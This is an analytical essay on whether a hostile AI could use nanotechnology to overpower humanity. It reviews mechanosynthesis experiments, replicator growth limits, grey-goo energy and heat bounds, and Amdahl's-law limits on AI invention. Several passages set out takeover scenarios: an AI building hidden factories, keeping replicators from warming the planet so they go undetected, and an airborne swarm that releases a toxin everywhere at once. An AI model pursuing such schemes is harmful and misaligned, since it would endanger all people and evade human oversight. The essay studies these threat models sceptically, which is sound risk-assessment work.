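*A Matter of Size* (2006), an independent National Research Council review requested by the US Congress, found that self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves, was already good enough to manufacture materials and simple devices. But simple self-assembly has no way to correct errors, so the chance of a critical mistake grows with the number of parts, until almost none of the products work. Manufacturers get round this by restricting how the parts can move or by removing bad parts between stages. Drexler's proposed factory would restrict the parts' movement to an extreme degree.

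According to Open Philanthropy, the committee found no specific technical flaw in Drexler's own calculations but did not trust them to predict what a real factory could do. In its report, the committee concluded that the attainable speeds, error rates and efficiencies "cannot be reliably predicted at this time" and recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. But it gave the subject only a couple of pages, which seem to be mainly about the mobile assemblers.

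Open Philanthropy later interviewed five specialists, including Drexler, who generally thought some form of atomically precise manufacturing was feasible in principle. Drexler and the researcher Chris Phoenix said a version powerful enough to be dangerous might take only a decade with substantial investment and an agreed plan. The other three expected it to take longer. All five thought anyone who watched the field closely was extremely unlikely to be surprised, unless there was a secret crash programme. That exception would cover an AI working in secret.

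### Two decades of mostly theory

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two theorists who had taken up Drexler's ideas, started the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s. They planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, use it to assemble complex structures, run many assembly operations in parallel by about 2023, and have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Nearly everything the collaboration published was theoretical. In one early simulation, a germanium-based tool left its pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface in only one run out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation, the tool succeeded every time.

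Only one experimental team took part, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, who had previously criticised the approach. His team gave up on diamond after about ten months because its surface is so hard to image atom by atom that they could not have told whether a placement had worked. They turned to silicon and used the pull of a microscope tip to flip a tilted pair of surface atoms from one position to the other, as Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues recount in *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (2026), a review that Moriarty co-wrote. In hundreds of attempts on the undisturbed surface, they never flipped one pair without also flipping a neighbour. The collaboration faded in the early 2010s without placing a single carbon atom on diamond.

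### A microscope turned upside down

Freitas and Merkle also helped write the CBN papers. The company is based in Ottawa and funded by the Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government. It began by changing the instrument.

A scanning tunnelling microscope normally has a sharp metal tip that moves across a surface without touching it. A voltage drives a small current across the gap, and this current changes so steeply with distance that the microscope can pick out single atoms. Researchers have also used such tips to move atoms since around 1990. But they rarely know how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, and the arrangement can change whenever the tip touches something. This makes it hard to repeat a chemical reaction in which the tip is one of the reagents.

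In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) swapped the usual roles of the probe and the sample. Their probe is a silicon pyramid about a fifth of a millimetre tall. Heating it to 1,200 °C for five minutes leaves a clean, flat terrace of silicon atoms at its top, tens of nanometres across. A second piece of silicon, with tall, sharp molecules scattered over it, faces the pyramid. When the pyramid passes over one of these molecules, the molecule acts as the tip and produces an image of the pyramid. The pyramid's flat top is the workpiece, and each molecule is used both to image it and to modify it. Once a molecule has reacted, the operator moves to a fresh one and returns to the same spot on the workpiece.

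The body of the molecule is a small cage like those found in diamond, with one carbon atom replaced by germanium. Three legs anchor it to the silicon. Two carbon atoms at the top are capped by an iodine atom, which keeps them from reacting too early. The experiments took place at 4.4 kelvin (about −269 °C) in a vacuum chamber with less than a trillionth of normal air pressure.

As a first test, the team removed single hydrogen atoms from a silicon workpiece. They raised the voltage to knock the iodine off the molecule, which exposed its reactive carbon, and lined the molecule up with the chosen hydrogen atom. Then they set the voltage to zero, so that no current could drive the reaction, and moved the molecule and workpiece together and apart again. If nothing had changed, they tried again 50 picometres closer, about a third of the length of a carbon–carbon bond. They removed the right atom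 in 27 of 28 trials.

Barrera and colleagues used calculations to explain why this works even in extreme cold. At the wider of two separations they modelled, the hydrogen atom faces an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts, roughly three thousand times the typical thermal energy at 4.4 kelvin, so it stays where it is. Closing the gap removes the barrier, so the atom can move without the heat that ordinary chemical reactions rely on. It moves to the carbon, where its energy is about 2 electronvolts lower.

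### Placing carbon

Adding atoms is a more direct test of Smalley's sticky fingers, because the tool has to let go of what it carries. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the same molecule to place its two carbon atoms:

1. They covered the workpiece with hydrogen so that it would not react.
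2. They removed two hydrogen atoms on either side of a trough in the surface, which left two reactive sites.
3. They knocked the iodine off a tool molecule and moved the molecule under the gap between the two sites.
4. They brought the two sides together until the carbon bonded to the silicon.
5. They pulled the two sides apart. The bond between the carbon and the germanium broke, and the carbon pair tipped over and bonded to the second site.

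They repeated this nine times to draw an X containing 18 carbon atoms. They also added carbon pairs to pairs already in place, making four-carbon chains of a kind nobody had reported before. The table gives their results for a four-step sequence that ends with two such chains side by side.

| Step | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair on silicon | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
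| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other pair to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

At these rates, the chance of completing all four steps without a mistake is about 70%. In 9 of the 24 failures, the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off the surrounding surface. Another 11 were one-off results that the team could not explain. The last step also had a recurring by-product, perhaps because the tool or the growing chain reacted with the neighboring chain. Errors may therefore become more common as the workpiece gets crowded, though 32 attempts are too few to be sure.

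When the two sides separate, either the germanium–carbon bond or the silicon–carbon bond must break, and the experiment works only if the germanium–carbon bond does. A simplified calculation gave the two bonds almost equal strengths, with the silicon–carbon bond slightly weaker, but in practice the germanium–carbon bond nearly always broke. This mismatch bears on how much designers could do by calculation alone.

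The team identified these structures indirectly, by comparing microscope images with simulated ones. Alonso Perez and colleagues give a reason for caution. In the 2010s several groups, including their own, published force-microscope images with bright lines where they expected hydrogen bonds. Similar lines later appeared between atoms that had no bond, because the flexible molecule on the tip had bent. Cowie and colleagues have evidence besides the resemblance between images. The tool's own images change repeatably when it loses its carbon, and the carbon pairs match a structure already known from other experiments. The evidence for the four-carbon chains is thinner because nobody had seen them before.

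### Bare silicon and a better tool

Without the protective hydrogen, the same tool was much less predictable. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) pressed it against bare silicon 197 times, and it left its carbon behind 107 times (54%). Often it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. Because they could not control which would happen, they could aim for a particular arrangement only when it took about five steps or fewer.

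To design a tool for removing silicon, they then replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which binds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in 63 of 63 trials at 4 kelvin and in 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. They used it to carve an L shape by removing about ten atoms in succession. Sometimes a second silicon atom came loose and stayed on the surface, and they showed that they could remove it with another tool. They call this a preliminary form of error correction.

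All of these results come from one company, CBN, which hopes to sell the technology and has applied for patents on it. CBN treats the underlying data as intellectual property, though academics can ask to see them. Confirmation by an outside laboratory would add more than another paper from CBN. The general principle has some independent support. Alonso Perez and colleagues credit two earlier groups with using a microscope tip to put single hydrogen atoms back on silicon mechanically, which the Nottingham group had tried and failed to do.

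### What is left of Smalley's objections

If the results hold up, Smalley's objections about fingers and water were wrong. A single molecule placed the carbon without any others to hold the surrounding atoms in line, and it released the carbon because its designers had included a bond that would break first. All of this happened in a vacuum, so water wasn't needed.

*Mechanosynthesis*, a newsletter article about the CBN papers, argues that the real dispute was always whether physics and chemistry permit reliable control of reactions by position. It notes that Drexler never denied the need for many reactions, error correction and automation. This is fair to Drexler, but Smalley's last letter was about the range of reactions as well as their reliability. The list of reactions is still very short, though it now includes removing hydrogen, removing silicon, placing carbon pairs on silicon and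 joining carbon to carbon. Both men also said that the atoms around a reaction matter a great deal, and the difference between 93% on prepared silicon and 54% on bare silicon supports this.

Mechanosynthesis now counts as shown in part, although the kind Drexler had in mind was physics only at the time of the debate. A molecular assembler is still physics only. Nobody has used mechanosynthesis to make one, or even to make a moving part, a block of diamondoid or anything that copies itself. Each CBN tool is used up after delivering one pair of carbon atoms, and chemists make the tools by ordinary synthesis, whereas an assembler would have to make or reload its own. Drexler's factory was also meant to run at room temperature, where thermal motion moves the tip of a given arm almost nine times as far as it does at 4 kelvin.

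### How mistakes add up

One proposed manipulator arm contains 2,596 atoms. Suppose that a machine could build the arm by placing 1,298 carbon pairs, and that each placement worked 93% of the time. This is generous, because CBN has only placed carbon on the surface of a silicon crystal, and the arm is a three-dimensional machine. If nobody repairs any mistakes, the chance of a perfect arm is 0.93 multiplied by itself 1,298 times:

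0.93¹²⁹⁸ ≈ 10⁻⁴¹

The arm would come out perfect about once in 10⁴¹ tries. For an even chance, the failure rate *e* would have to be about one in 1,900 placements, since (1 − *e*)¹²⁹⁸ must equal 0.5.

CBN removed silicon without a failure in 163 trials, but that is too few to show that any operation has a failure rate below one in 1,900. A tool that failed on average once in 60 tries would still have about a 6% chance of completing 163 trials without a failure. To be 95% confident of a rate below one in 1,900, the company would need about 5,600 successes in a row.

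The figure of 10⁴¹ assumes that failed placements are never repaired, so it doesn't by itself refute the whole idea. A machine that checked every placement, removed any failure and tried again would need about 1,400 attempts, compared with 1,298 for a perfect machine. The arm would come out perfect at least half the time if no more than about one failure in 140 escaped repair.

The machine could also build the arm in small blocks and discard the bad ones, as the National Research Council committee suggested for complex products. A block of ten placements comes out right 48% of the time, so getting 130 good blocks would take about 270 tries. The machine would then have to detach the blocks and join them without damage, which nobody has done with parts like these. Drexler's designs also include spare components, so that a few misplaced atoms would not stop the factory.

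CBN operators already check their work by taking an image after every approach. Repair methods are less advanced. Removing a loose silicon atom is probably one of the easier repairs. A misplaced carbon pair would be harder to remove, since Blue and colleagues put the strength of a silicon–carbon bond at roughly twice that of a silicon–silicon bond. Error rates are therefore a serious engineering problem for atom-by-atom construction, but they don't prove that it cannot work.

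### How long it would take

Speed looks like a bigger obstacle. A machine of a billion carbon atoms would take 500 million placements to build, though it would have far fewer atoms than a bacterium and, as a cube of diamond, would be less than 200 nanometres across. The table assumes that a single probe does all the work and never makes a mistake. One placement an hour is a guess at a realistic rate when operators have to find a fresh molecule, uncap it, line it up and take several images each time.

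| Assumed rate | 2,596-atom arm | Billion-atom machine |
|---|---|---|
| One placement an hour | 54 days | 57,000 years |
| One placement a second | 22 minutes | 16 years |
| A million placements a second (Drexler's figure) | About a thousandth of a second | 8 minutes |

If the true rate is ten placements an hour, the billion-atom machine still takes 5,700 years. A million probes working in parallel at one placement an hour would finish it in about three weeks, but someone would have to build the probes and keep them cold and under vacuum. For a machine this size to have an even chance of coming out perfect without repair, only about one placement in 720 million could fail.

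In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas predicted that the first simple assembler would be a large device, perhaps a modified probe microscope, and very slow because it would have to move big components to place tiny ones. Drexler's million operations a second depend on shrinking the moving parts, since a part a million times smaller can move back and forth a million times as often. On this route, the big, slow machines would have to build the first small, fast ones. Going from one placement an hour to a million a second is a speed-up of 3.6 billion times, and nobody has yet taken the first step of building a small machine with a large one in this way.

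### What AI can do for the microscopes

Automation is an obvious way to speed up atom-by-atom assembly. Alonso Perez and colleagues ask whether AI could scale it up to useful sizes and how close it could come to Drexler's nanofactory. They treat both as open questions for the next decade or more.

Some steps of building atom by atom are already automated. Computers were assembling simple atomic patterns by themselves more than a decade ago, and one group made an atomic memory with many thousands of automated moves. More recently, programs have learned by trial and error to pull molecules out of a layer one at a time and to move single silver atoms across a silver surface. Other programs can assess the condition of a microscope tip from a few lines of an image, or recondition a bad tip without human help.

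Most assembly of this kind slides atoms along a surface, but an assembler would also have to build upwards. This is harder because dropping an atom from a tip often changes the tip. The Nottingham group deposited five copper atoms in a row, but they describe such runs as "the exception rather than the norm". More often, one good deposit is followed by a clump. They still built a compact three-atom cluster that they could not make by sliding atoms together. They also note that other groups have transferred single atoms much more consistently.

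Alonso Perez and colleagues write that anything like atomically precise manufacturing would need an AI that can recognise what is under the tip, keep the tip in a suitable state, correct mistakes and decide what to do next. They expect the irregular shapes of real tips to be especially difficult to handle. CBN's method avoids some of this trouble because every tool is a fresh molecule with a known structure. Combining it with the learning programs seems a natural next step, and an AI that ran many microscopes day and night could plausibly place atoms far faster than human operators do. The AI would still have to discover most of the reactions that a diamondoid machine requires, and it is unclear whether it could do so without years of trial and error.

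Yudkowsky's protein route doesn't use microscopes, and Drexler also prefers to begin with soft biological materials. Proteins assemble themselves in enormous numbers in water at room temperature, so this route would avoid the speed problem, but it gives up the direct control over single bonds that CBN has begun to demonstrate. The soft machines would eventually have to build hard ones, and the physicist Richard Jones, one of the specialists Open Philanthropy interviewed, was sceptical that they could.

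## Could self-replicating machines be made, and how fast could they spread?

Atom-by-atom construction is so slow that the nanotechnology scenarios all depend on replicators, things that make copies of themselves from their surroundings. Living replicators are common, and some copy themselves quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, note that many algae double in ten to twenty hours using sunlight, and one recently developed strain in just over two. Some bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes when food is plentiful. These organisms show that self-copying machines a thousandth of a millimetre across are possible, and they count as "in use" on the four grades of evidence.

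But an alga makes only more algae. The scenarios need a replicator that also builds whatever its designer wants, including weapons and computers. Ribosomes follow instructions but make only proteins, though proteins can go on to make other materials, as they do in bone and wood. Yudkowsky and Soares propose extending this chain by designing proteins that work as tools, then using them to work up to devices that place single atoms.

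### What evolution may have missed

The supplement offers reasons why evolution never produced such machines, even if they are possible. A folded protein keeps its shape mainly through attractions at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. This looseness helped evolution, because a loosely held structure often still works after a random change, and occasionally works better. An engineer doesn't need a material that tolerates random changes. Evolution also cannot work towards a part that is useless until it is finished, such as an arm for placing atoms. Freely rotating wheels are simple and useful, yet Yudkowsky and Soares count only three that ever evolved, all of them molecular.

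They add that evolution is slow. By their figures, a mutation that raises reproductive success by 3% takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. This helps explain why animals have so many clumsy designs, but explains much less about microbes, which have been evolving for more than three billion years. The Earth has about 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria. If they all mixed freely, the same formula would give about 4,700 generations, or 13 years at one generation a day.

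An artificial replicator would have to compete with fast-growing organisms such as bacteria and algae. Evolution has probably left a lot of room for improvement with materials that life never uses, but much less in growing quickly on whatever resources are available. Capturing sunlight is an exception, since commercial solar cells turn about a fifth of the sunlight that hits them into electricity, while most crops store around 1% of it.

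### Wet parts and dry parts

Critics of diamondoid replicators argue that a machine this small needs the soft, wet chemistry of cells. An enzyme has to change shape to grip a molecule, release it, and use one reaction to drive another. It keeps its proper shape because it sits in water. Proteins also shake violently at room temperature, so a protein arm could not hold an atom steadily over a target. A rigid arm could, but it would still need enzymes, or something like them, to supply its fuel and ingredients. The cell would then do nearly all the work, and the rigid arm would have little use beyond building more rigid arms.

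The moving parts of a dry machine would tend to stick together, because surfaces attract each other strongly at this scale. The ingredients for building diamond are reactive enough to destroy enzymes or combine with air and water, so the machine would need a vacuum inside, and some gas would leak in whenever it took in raw material. Metal atoms added one by one in air or water would mostly turn to oxide. Finished diamond is so stable that a machine in a diamond shell might have no way to open the shell and let a copy out.

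Proponents usually reply that each of these objections assumes a design that changes one feature of a cell and keeps the rest. A designer could change several at once, for example by passing power through a sealed wall as electricity or motion, so that no fuel had to enter. The carbon-placing experiments in Ottawa also count against the claim that controlled chemistry needs enzymes, since a small stiff molecule placed the carbon without water. But those experiments took place in a large vacuum chamber near absolute zero, and nobody has shown how a machine drifting through the air could maintain such conditions inside it. The critics have good reasons to think a diamond bacterium would be very hard to make, but they haven't proved it impossible.

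Some defenders drop the diamond bacterium and suggest that living cells could do the growing, while dry machines in a protected place make whatever cells cannot. An AI trying to build its own industry would lose little by this, because it needs factories more than it needs replicators that spread in the wild. It would still have to get mechanosynthesis working at scale, but the machines would not have to outcompete bacteria outdoors.

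Outdoors, a replicator would need the same light, carbon, nitrogen and metals as living things do. These can be scarce. In much of the open ocean, for example, a lack of iron limits plankton growth. A replicator that nothing could eat might still outcompete existing organisms without growing faster, as invasive species often do. Cells built from mirror-image molecules, which have never evolved, might have that advantage.

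Nobody is likely to make a runaway replicator by mistake. In GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), which draws on the same interviews as the Open Philanthropy review, Drexler says they are physically possible but would take deliberate design. Chris Phoenix agrees that they are possible and thinks someone will probably try to make them eventually. Both men expect other dangers from the technology, such as cheap mass-produced weapons, to come first. Richard Jones and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone consider a grey goo disaster distant and perhaps unlikely. The low risk of an accident does little to weaken arguments about a hostile AI, because they assume the AI would build replicators deliberately.

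### What laboratories had built by 2026

The first step of the protein route is going well. *Protein engineering* (2026), a review of four decades of work, reports that designers now make new proteins with useful properties unknown in nature, without having fully solved the physics of protein folding. Designing proteins that move is harder. According to *Protein Design Enters the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026), AI predicts fixed shapes very well but struggles with the shape changes that many proteins depend on. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* (2026) calls the design of motion a major challenge. A protein tool that places atoms would have to move in a controlled way, so progress on fixed shapes is weak evidence of how close such a tool is.

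Designed enzymes show a similar gap, though it is closing in places. *Bridging Algorithms and Biocatalysis* (2026) finds that enzymes designed from scratch are generally less efficient than natural ones. *From Algorithms to Assets* (2026) describes designed hydrolases, enzymes that split molecules using water, the best of which reached an efficiency of 2.2 × 10⁵ per molar per second, about average for a natural enzyme. The designers had checked that the working parts stayed in position at every step of the reaction. Laboratories still have to test thousands of designs, which *Applications and limitations of AI tools in enzyme design* (Teijeiro‐Juiz, Egeler and colleagues, 2026) lists among the main bottlenecks.

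Other researchers are trying to build a replicator from purified biological parts. Many of them start with the PURE system, a mixture of ribosomes, enzymes and small molecules that makes proteins outside a cell. In *PURE makes PURE*, Mottaghi and Maerkl (2026) got the system to produce all 36 of its non-ribosomal proteins, and a fresh mixture made with the new proteins worked. But a reaction containing 350 micrograms of these proteins yielded only 28 micrograms of replacements, or 8%. The system would have to make more than ten times as much to replace them all, and someone would still need to supply the ribosomes.

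Ribosomes are harder to make because dozens of parts have to fold and fit together in the right order. A bacterial ribosome has a small half and a large half. A team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel made the small half assemble itself from its genes. In October 2026, the same team reported in *Autonomous Biogenesis of Early and Late Assembly Intermediates* (Avidan, Levy and colleagues) that it had produced all 33 proteins and both RNA strands of the large half in one reaction. With six helper genes, the parts reached a late stage of assembly but did not form a working half. Other groups have assembled working ribosomes in the extracted contents of bacteria, which seem to contain helpers that the team's purified mixture lacks, though nobody yet knows what all of them are.

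The most complete artificial cell so far is SpudCell, from the laboratories of Kate Adamala and Aaron Engelhart. The University of Minnesota's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* (2026) describes how it feeds, grows, divides and copies its genome, which has only 90,000 base pairs split across seven pieces of DNA. When the researchers gave some cells a genetic change that made them grow faster, they outcompeted the originals within five generations. The researchers had to introduce that change themselves because the enzyme that copies SpudCell's DNA makes too few mistakes for evolution to work on, as Adamala explains in Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026).

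SpudCell has no metabolism of its own and depends on small bubbles containing sugar, fats, enzymes and ribosomes, which fuse with its membrane and empty their contents inside. Everything then mixes at random, and Adamala told Science News, in *No, SpudCells aren’t alive* (2026), "We cannot have this gumbo." The ribosomes come from the bacterium *E. coli* and wear out. After five divisions the cells are faltering, and Youmshajekian (2026), in *Did scientists just create synthetic life?*, reports that only about 30% still have a complete genome. Separately, *A synthetic cell with integrated DNA self-replication and lipid biosynthesis* (2026) combined DNA copying with production of membrane material, which SpudCell has to receive from outside.

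An artificial cell built from scratch is therefore shown in part. But even a perfected SpudCell would only match what bacteria already do, and an AI could obtain a replicator more easily by altering an existing microbe. A general-purpose builder would require a further step, in which biological machinery makes tools that build non-biological machines to order. Nobody has taken that step, so the general-purpose builder remains physics only.

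### A hundred doublings

Suppose someone made a replicator of 10⁻¹⁵ kg, roughly the mass of a bacterium, and its population doubled every hour, the rate Yudkowsky and Soares give for machines of Drexler's kind. The population would reach 10¹⁵ kg in about 100 hours, or just over four days, because growing by a factor of 10³⁰ takes about 100 doublings (2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰).

The arithmetic is correct but assumes unlimited resources. A bacterium that divided every 20 minutes would reach the same point in 33 hours, but real bacteria run out of food first.

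Solar-powered machines would run short of sunlight. If each kilogram takes 10⁸ joules to build, building 10¹⁵ kg of them takes 10²³ joules. Clouds and air reflect or absorb nearly half of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, leaving about 9.4 × 10¹⁶ watts at the ground. It would take all of that sunlight for about 12 days to supply 10²³ joules.

Sunlight provides enough energy for the machines to double every hour for the first 92 doublings, or just under four days. They then weigh about 5 × 10¹² kg, 0.5% of the final mass. Doubling again within the hour would take 5 × 10²⁰ joules, but only 3.4 × 10²⁰ joules of sunlight arrive in an hour. Sunlight limits growth from then on, and the remaining 99.5% takes about 12 days. If the machines doubled every minute, the whole process would still take more than 12 days, compared with about 16 when they double every hour.

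These times assume that the machines cover land and sea and waste nothing. The table shows how much longer construction takes with less usable light.

| Light the machines can use | Power | Time to build 10¹⁵ kg |
|---|---|---|
| All sunlight, with no losses in the air | 1.75 × 10¹⁷ W | 6.6 days |
| All sunlight that reaches the ground | 9.4 × 10¹⁶ W | 12 days |
| A tenth of the sunlight that reaches the ground | 9.4 × 10¹⁵ W | 4 months |
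| Visible light on land, 8 hours a day, 30% efficiency | 6 × 10¹⁵ W | 6 months |

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) gives the first and last power figures and the energy requirement of 10⁸ joules per kilogram, which Freitas took from Drexler. A better design might need less energy, but if the machines got their carbon from the air, they would still need at least 3.3 × 10⁷ joules or so per kilogram, because turning carbon dioxide into diamond stores that much energy however efficient the process is. The times could therefore fall to a third at best. The final mass affects the times more. On Freitas's estimates, 10¹⁵ kg is nearly all the carbon in living things and about twice the carbon in the atmosphere. A swarm a thousandth of that size would still weigh a billion tonnes, and the supply of light would hardly slow its growth.

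### Eating the biosphere

Freitas calls the consumption of the biosphere by artificial replicators "ecophagy", a more exact name for grey goo. His paper is still the most detailed attempt to work out how fast it could happen. Replicators that consumed plants could use the energy stored in them instead of waiting for sunlight. Burning all living matter would release about 10²³ joules.

The smallest machine Freitas thought plausible would have about 70 million atoms, including two of Drexler's arms and a simple computer, and would copy itself in 100 seconds. With unlimited food and no other obstacles, one machine could convert the biosphere into copies of itself in 7,600 seconds, or about two hours. Freitas rounds this fastest case to 10⁴ seconds, then considers what would slow it down.

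Distance would slow the machines' spread only if they started in one place. Winds of 10 metres per second would take about a month to carry them everywhere from a single site, but starting from a million evenly spaced sites would cut this to 40 minutes. Scarce elements could also slow copying. The designs Freitas examined are 4–8% sulphur, while the human body, which he uses to represent living matter, contains about 0.2%, so a machine might take up to 41 times as long to copy itself while it collected enough. A designer could avoid part of this delay by using other elements.

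Heat is a tighter limit, because the machines would warm their surroundings. At 10⁸ joules per kilogram, Freitas calculates that the last doubling would have to take at least about 12 days to keep the Earth's surface below the boiling point of water. Limiting the warming to 4°C, to make the machines harder to detect, would stretch it to about 20 months. A process that used a thousandth of the energy per kilogram could complete the last doubling in about 1,000 seconds and still keep the surface below boiling, but Freitas knew of no design that came close to that efficiency.

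Freitas's 20-month figure looks too long by his own numbers. It assumes that the last doubling releases 5 × 10²³ joules, five times the energy he says the entire biosphere contains. At the same 4°C of warming, the Earth would radiate away 10²³ joules in about four months. Heat still rules out the two-hour case for any known chemistry, but people would have less time to react than Freitas thought.

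He concludes that infrared satellites and regular sampling could detect ecophagy early enough to stop it, but stopping it would require defensive nanorobots as advanced as the attackers. In most AI scenarios, only the AI has such machines, so people might have months of warning but nothing to use against the replicators.

### Dust that lives in the air

Freitas separately considers airborne replicators, which would take carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and hydrogen from the air and run on sunlight. He calculates that the descendants of a single machine could block out the Sun in 2.0 days, with about three and a half hours between a 1% dimming, which instruments could detect, and full darkness. The machines would then shade one another, which would end their exponential growth, and they would take another 72 days to use up the rest of the carbon in the atmosphere.

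The two-day figure leaves out the time needed to spread around the world and assumes something like noon sunlight day and night. With average sunlight, Freitas's equation gives roughly one to two weeks. Whether the machines could exist is also uncertain. The programmer Hal Finney (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, pointed out that most of the larger nanomachine designs needed other elements, such as metals, which a machine could not get from clean air. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* adds that exponential growth assumes replicators that never wear out, whereas real ones would probably fail after some number of copies.

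Yudkowsky and Soares cite this paper for machines that would both darken the whole sky and eat every living thing within three days. That seems to merge two cases, since the airborne machines live on carbon dioxide and would harm plants mainly by shading them. But they also usefully correct Freitas, who took his result as a limit on how fast replicators could work. He had followed Drexler in assuming that a single radiation strike would disable a machine, so about 99% of each airborne machine's mass is shielding. Drexler meant that assumption to be cautious about what nanomachines could do, and it makes Freitas's replicators slower than they need to be, though other assumptions may make them too fast. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call his figure "more like a middling estimate" and suggest that the true minimum time to consume the biosphere might be three hours or thirty days, but almost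 surely not three years.

Freitas's paper does not set a firm limit in either direction on how fast self-replicating machines could spread, but three hours is still hard to believe. In his equations, removing the shielding altogether darkens the sky only four or five times sooner and does not reduce the heat. Releasing 10²³ joules in three hours would heat the Earth about fifty times as strongly as the Sun does, burning the plants before the machines could use them. Over thirty days, the same energy would warm the surface by about 14°C. Thirty days therefore fits within the heat limit, but three hours would require chemistry that wastes almost no energy as heat.

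### Poisoning everyone at once

The limits on light and heat apply to replicators that grow to an enormous mass. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe machines that would not need to grow that much. The machines would spread invisibly through the air until nearly everyone had inhaled at least one, then all release a toxin at a set time.

Such a swarm could be very small. A person breathes roughly 300 cubic metres of air a month. If air everywhere contained one machine per 13 cubic metres, people would inhale an average of 23 each in that time, and fewer than one person in a billion would inhale none. At 10⁻¹⁵ kg each, the machines would weigh about 300 kg in total. They would not dim the sky or warm the ground, and outdoor air contains thousands of times as many bacteria. The early warning that Freitas counted on would not work unless someone happened to be sampling the air for strange particles.

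The dose is a bigger problem. The supplement's toxin kills at about a millionth of a gram, a million times the mass of one of these machines, so a single inhaled machine could not carry enough. It would have to double about 20 times inside the body, or make the toxin there, without sunlight and without provoking the immune system. The machine would therefore need to function both in open air and inside the body. Mechanical damage would not be an easy alternative. Freitas estimated that a milligram of machines drilling through tissue on stored fuel would take about 60 years to kill someone.

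| Capability | Nearest existing example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply in open air using only light and gases | Algae, which also need minerals and liquid water | Physics only |
| Travel around the world on the wind | Dust and spores | In use |
| Survive sunlight and drying for weeks | Dormant spores, which do not grow | Shown in part |
| Multiply or make a toxin inside the body | Disease-causing bacteria | Shown in part |
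| Act at the same time everywhere | Daily clocks in living cells | Shown in part |
| Do all of this in one machine the size of a bacterium | None | Physics only |

Several of the abilities exist in nature, which makes this scenario harder to dismiss than a planet covered in goo. The first requirement is the most doubtful, but an attacker could avoid it by growing the machines elsewhere and releasing them from many places. Without such releases, wind would be slow to carry the machines to everyone, since air takes about a year to mix between the northern and southern hemispheres. The attacker would need only a few hundred kilograms of machines, but would also need a hidden factory and a way to distribute them, both of which people could discover.

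Yudkowsky and Soares expect that even a fully successful attack would kill "almost every human", with exceptions such as people who had spent the previous month on a submarine. That would be an unprecedented catastrophe, but extinction would require a second step to kill the survivors.

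## Could faster thinking replace slow experiments?

A molecular assembler or an airborne replicator matters to an argument about AI only if the AI could invent it in time. In most of the scenarios, the AI has months, or at best a few years, before people notice something and respond. Drexler published his ideas in the 1980s, and laboratories have only recently begun to place carbon atoms by mechanical force. At that pace the technology would arrive far too late, so the argument depends on an AI that invents things much faster than people do.

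### Ten thousand times faster

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a superintelligence could probably think at least 10,000 times as fast as a person on existing computer hardware. At that speed, it would get through a year's thought in 53 minutes. They accept that it would have to run some physical tests, but they doubt that testing would hinder it much, because they regard invention as mostly thinking.

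The speed itself may be possible. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a forum discussion, includes an estimate that dedicated chips could run an AI model one to two million times as fast as a brain. But this would take about 2,400 times as much hardware as GPT-4 was rumoured to use, and an AI that had escaped onto ordinary computers would run far more slowly.

Sceptics answer that thought alone cannot reveal how untested matter behaves, just as it cannot reveal how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back. An AI designing nanomachines would face thousands of unknowns, such as how the atoms on a particular surface rearrange or which of two bonds breaks first. On this view, it would have to find the answers as people do, through years of laboratory work.

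The hidden fingers are a poor analogy in one respect, because known laws of physics determine how carbon atoms behave, while nothing you know determines the number of fingers. An AI could in principle calculate the atoms' behavior instead of measuring it, so much of the disagreement is about whether that calculation is feasible.

### One slow stage

Both sides agree that some physical work would remain. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour, so the whole trip takes 72 minutes. That is 2.5 times as fast as before, and even instant travel could make the trip only three times as fast.

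The same reasoning works for research. Suppose that a fraction *f* of a project's time goes on physical work that nobody can hurry, and that an AI does everything else *s* times as fast. Then:

speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

The speed-up can't exceed 1/*f*, however large *s* becomes. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The table applies it to a project that would take people 20 years.

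| Speed-up of thinking | *f* = 20% | *f* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 times (5.6 years) | 9.2 times (2.2 years) |
| 100 times | 4.8 times (4.2 years) | 50 times (4.8 months) |
| 10,000 times | 5.0 times (4.0 years) | 99 times (2.4 months) |
| Unlimited | 5 times (4 years) | 100 times (2.4 months) |

When *f* is 20%, raising the speed of thought from 100 times to 10,000 times saves about two months out of about four years. The AI could finish the project within three months only if *f* were no more than 1.25%. The value of *f* therefore matters much more than the figure of 10,000, and nobody knows that value for nanotechnology. Only work that delays the rest of the project counts towards *f*, so two one-month experiments run in parallel count as one month.

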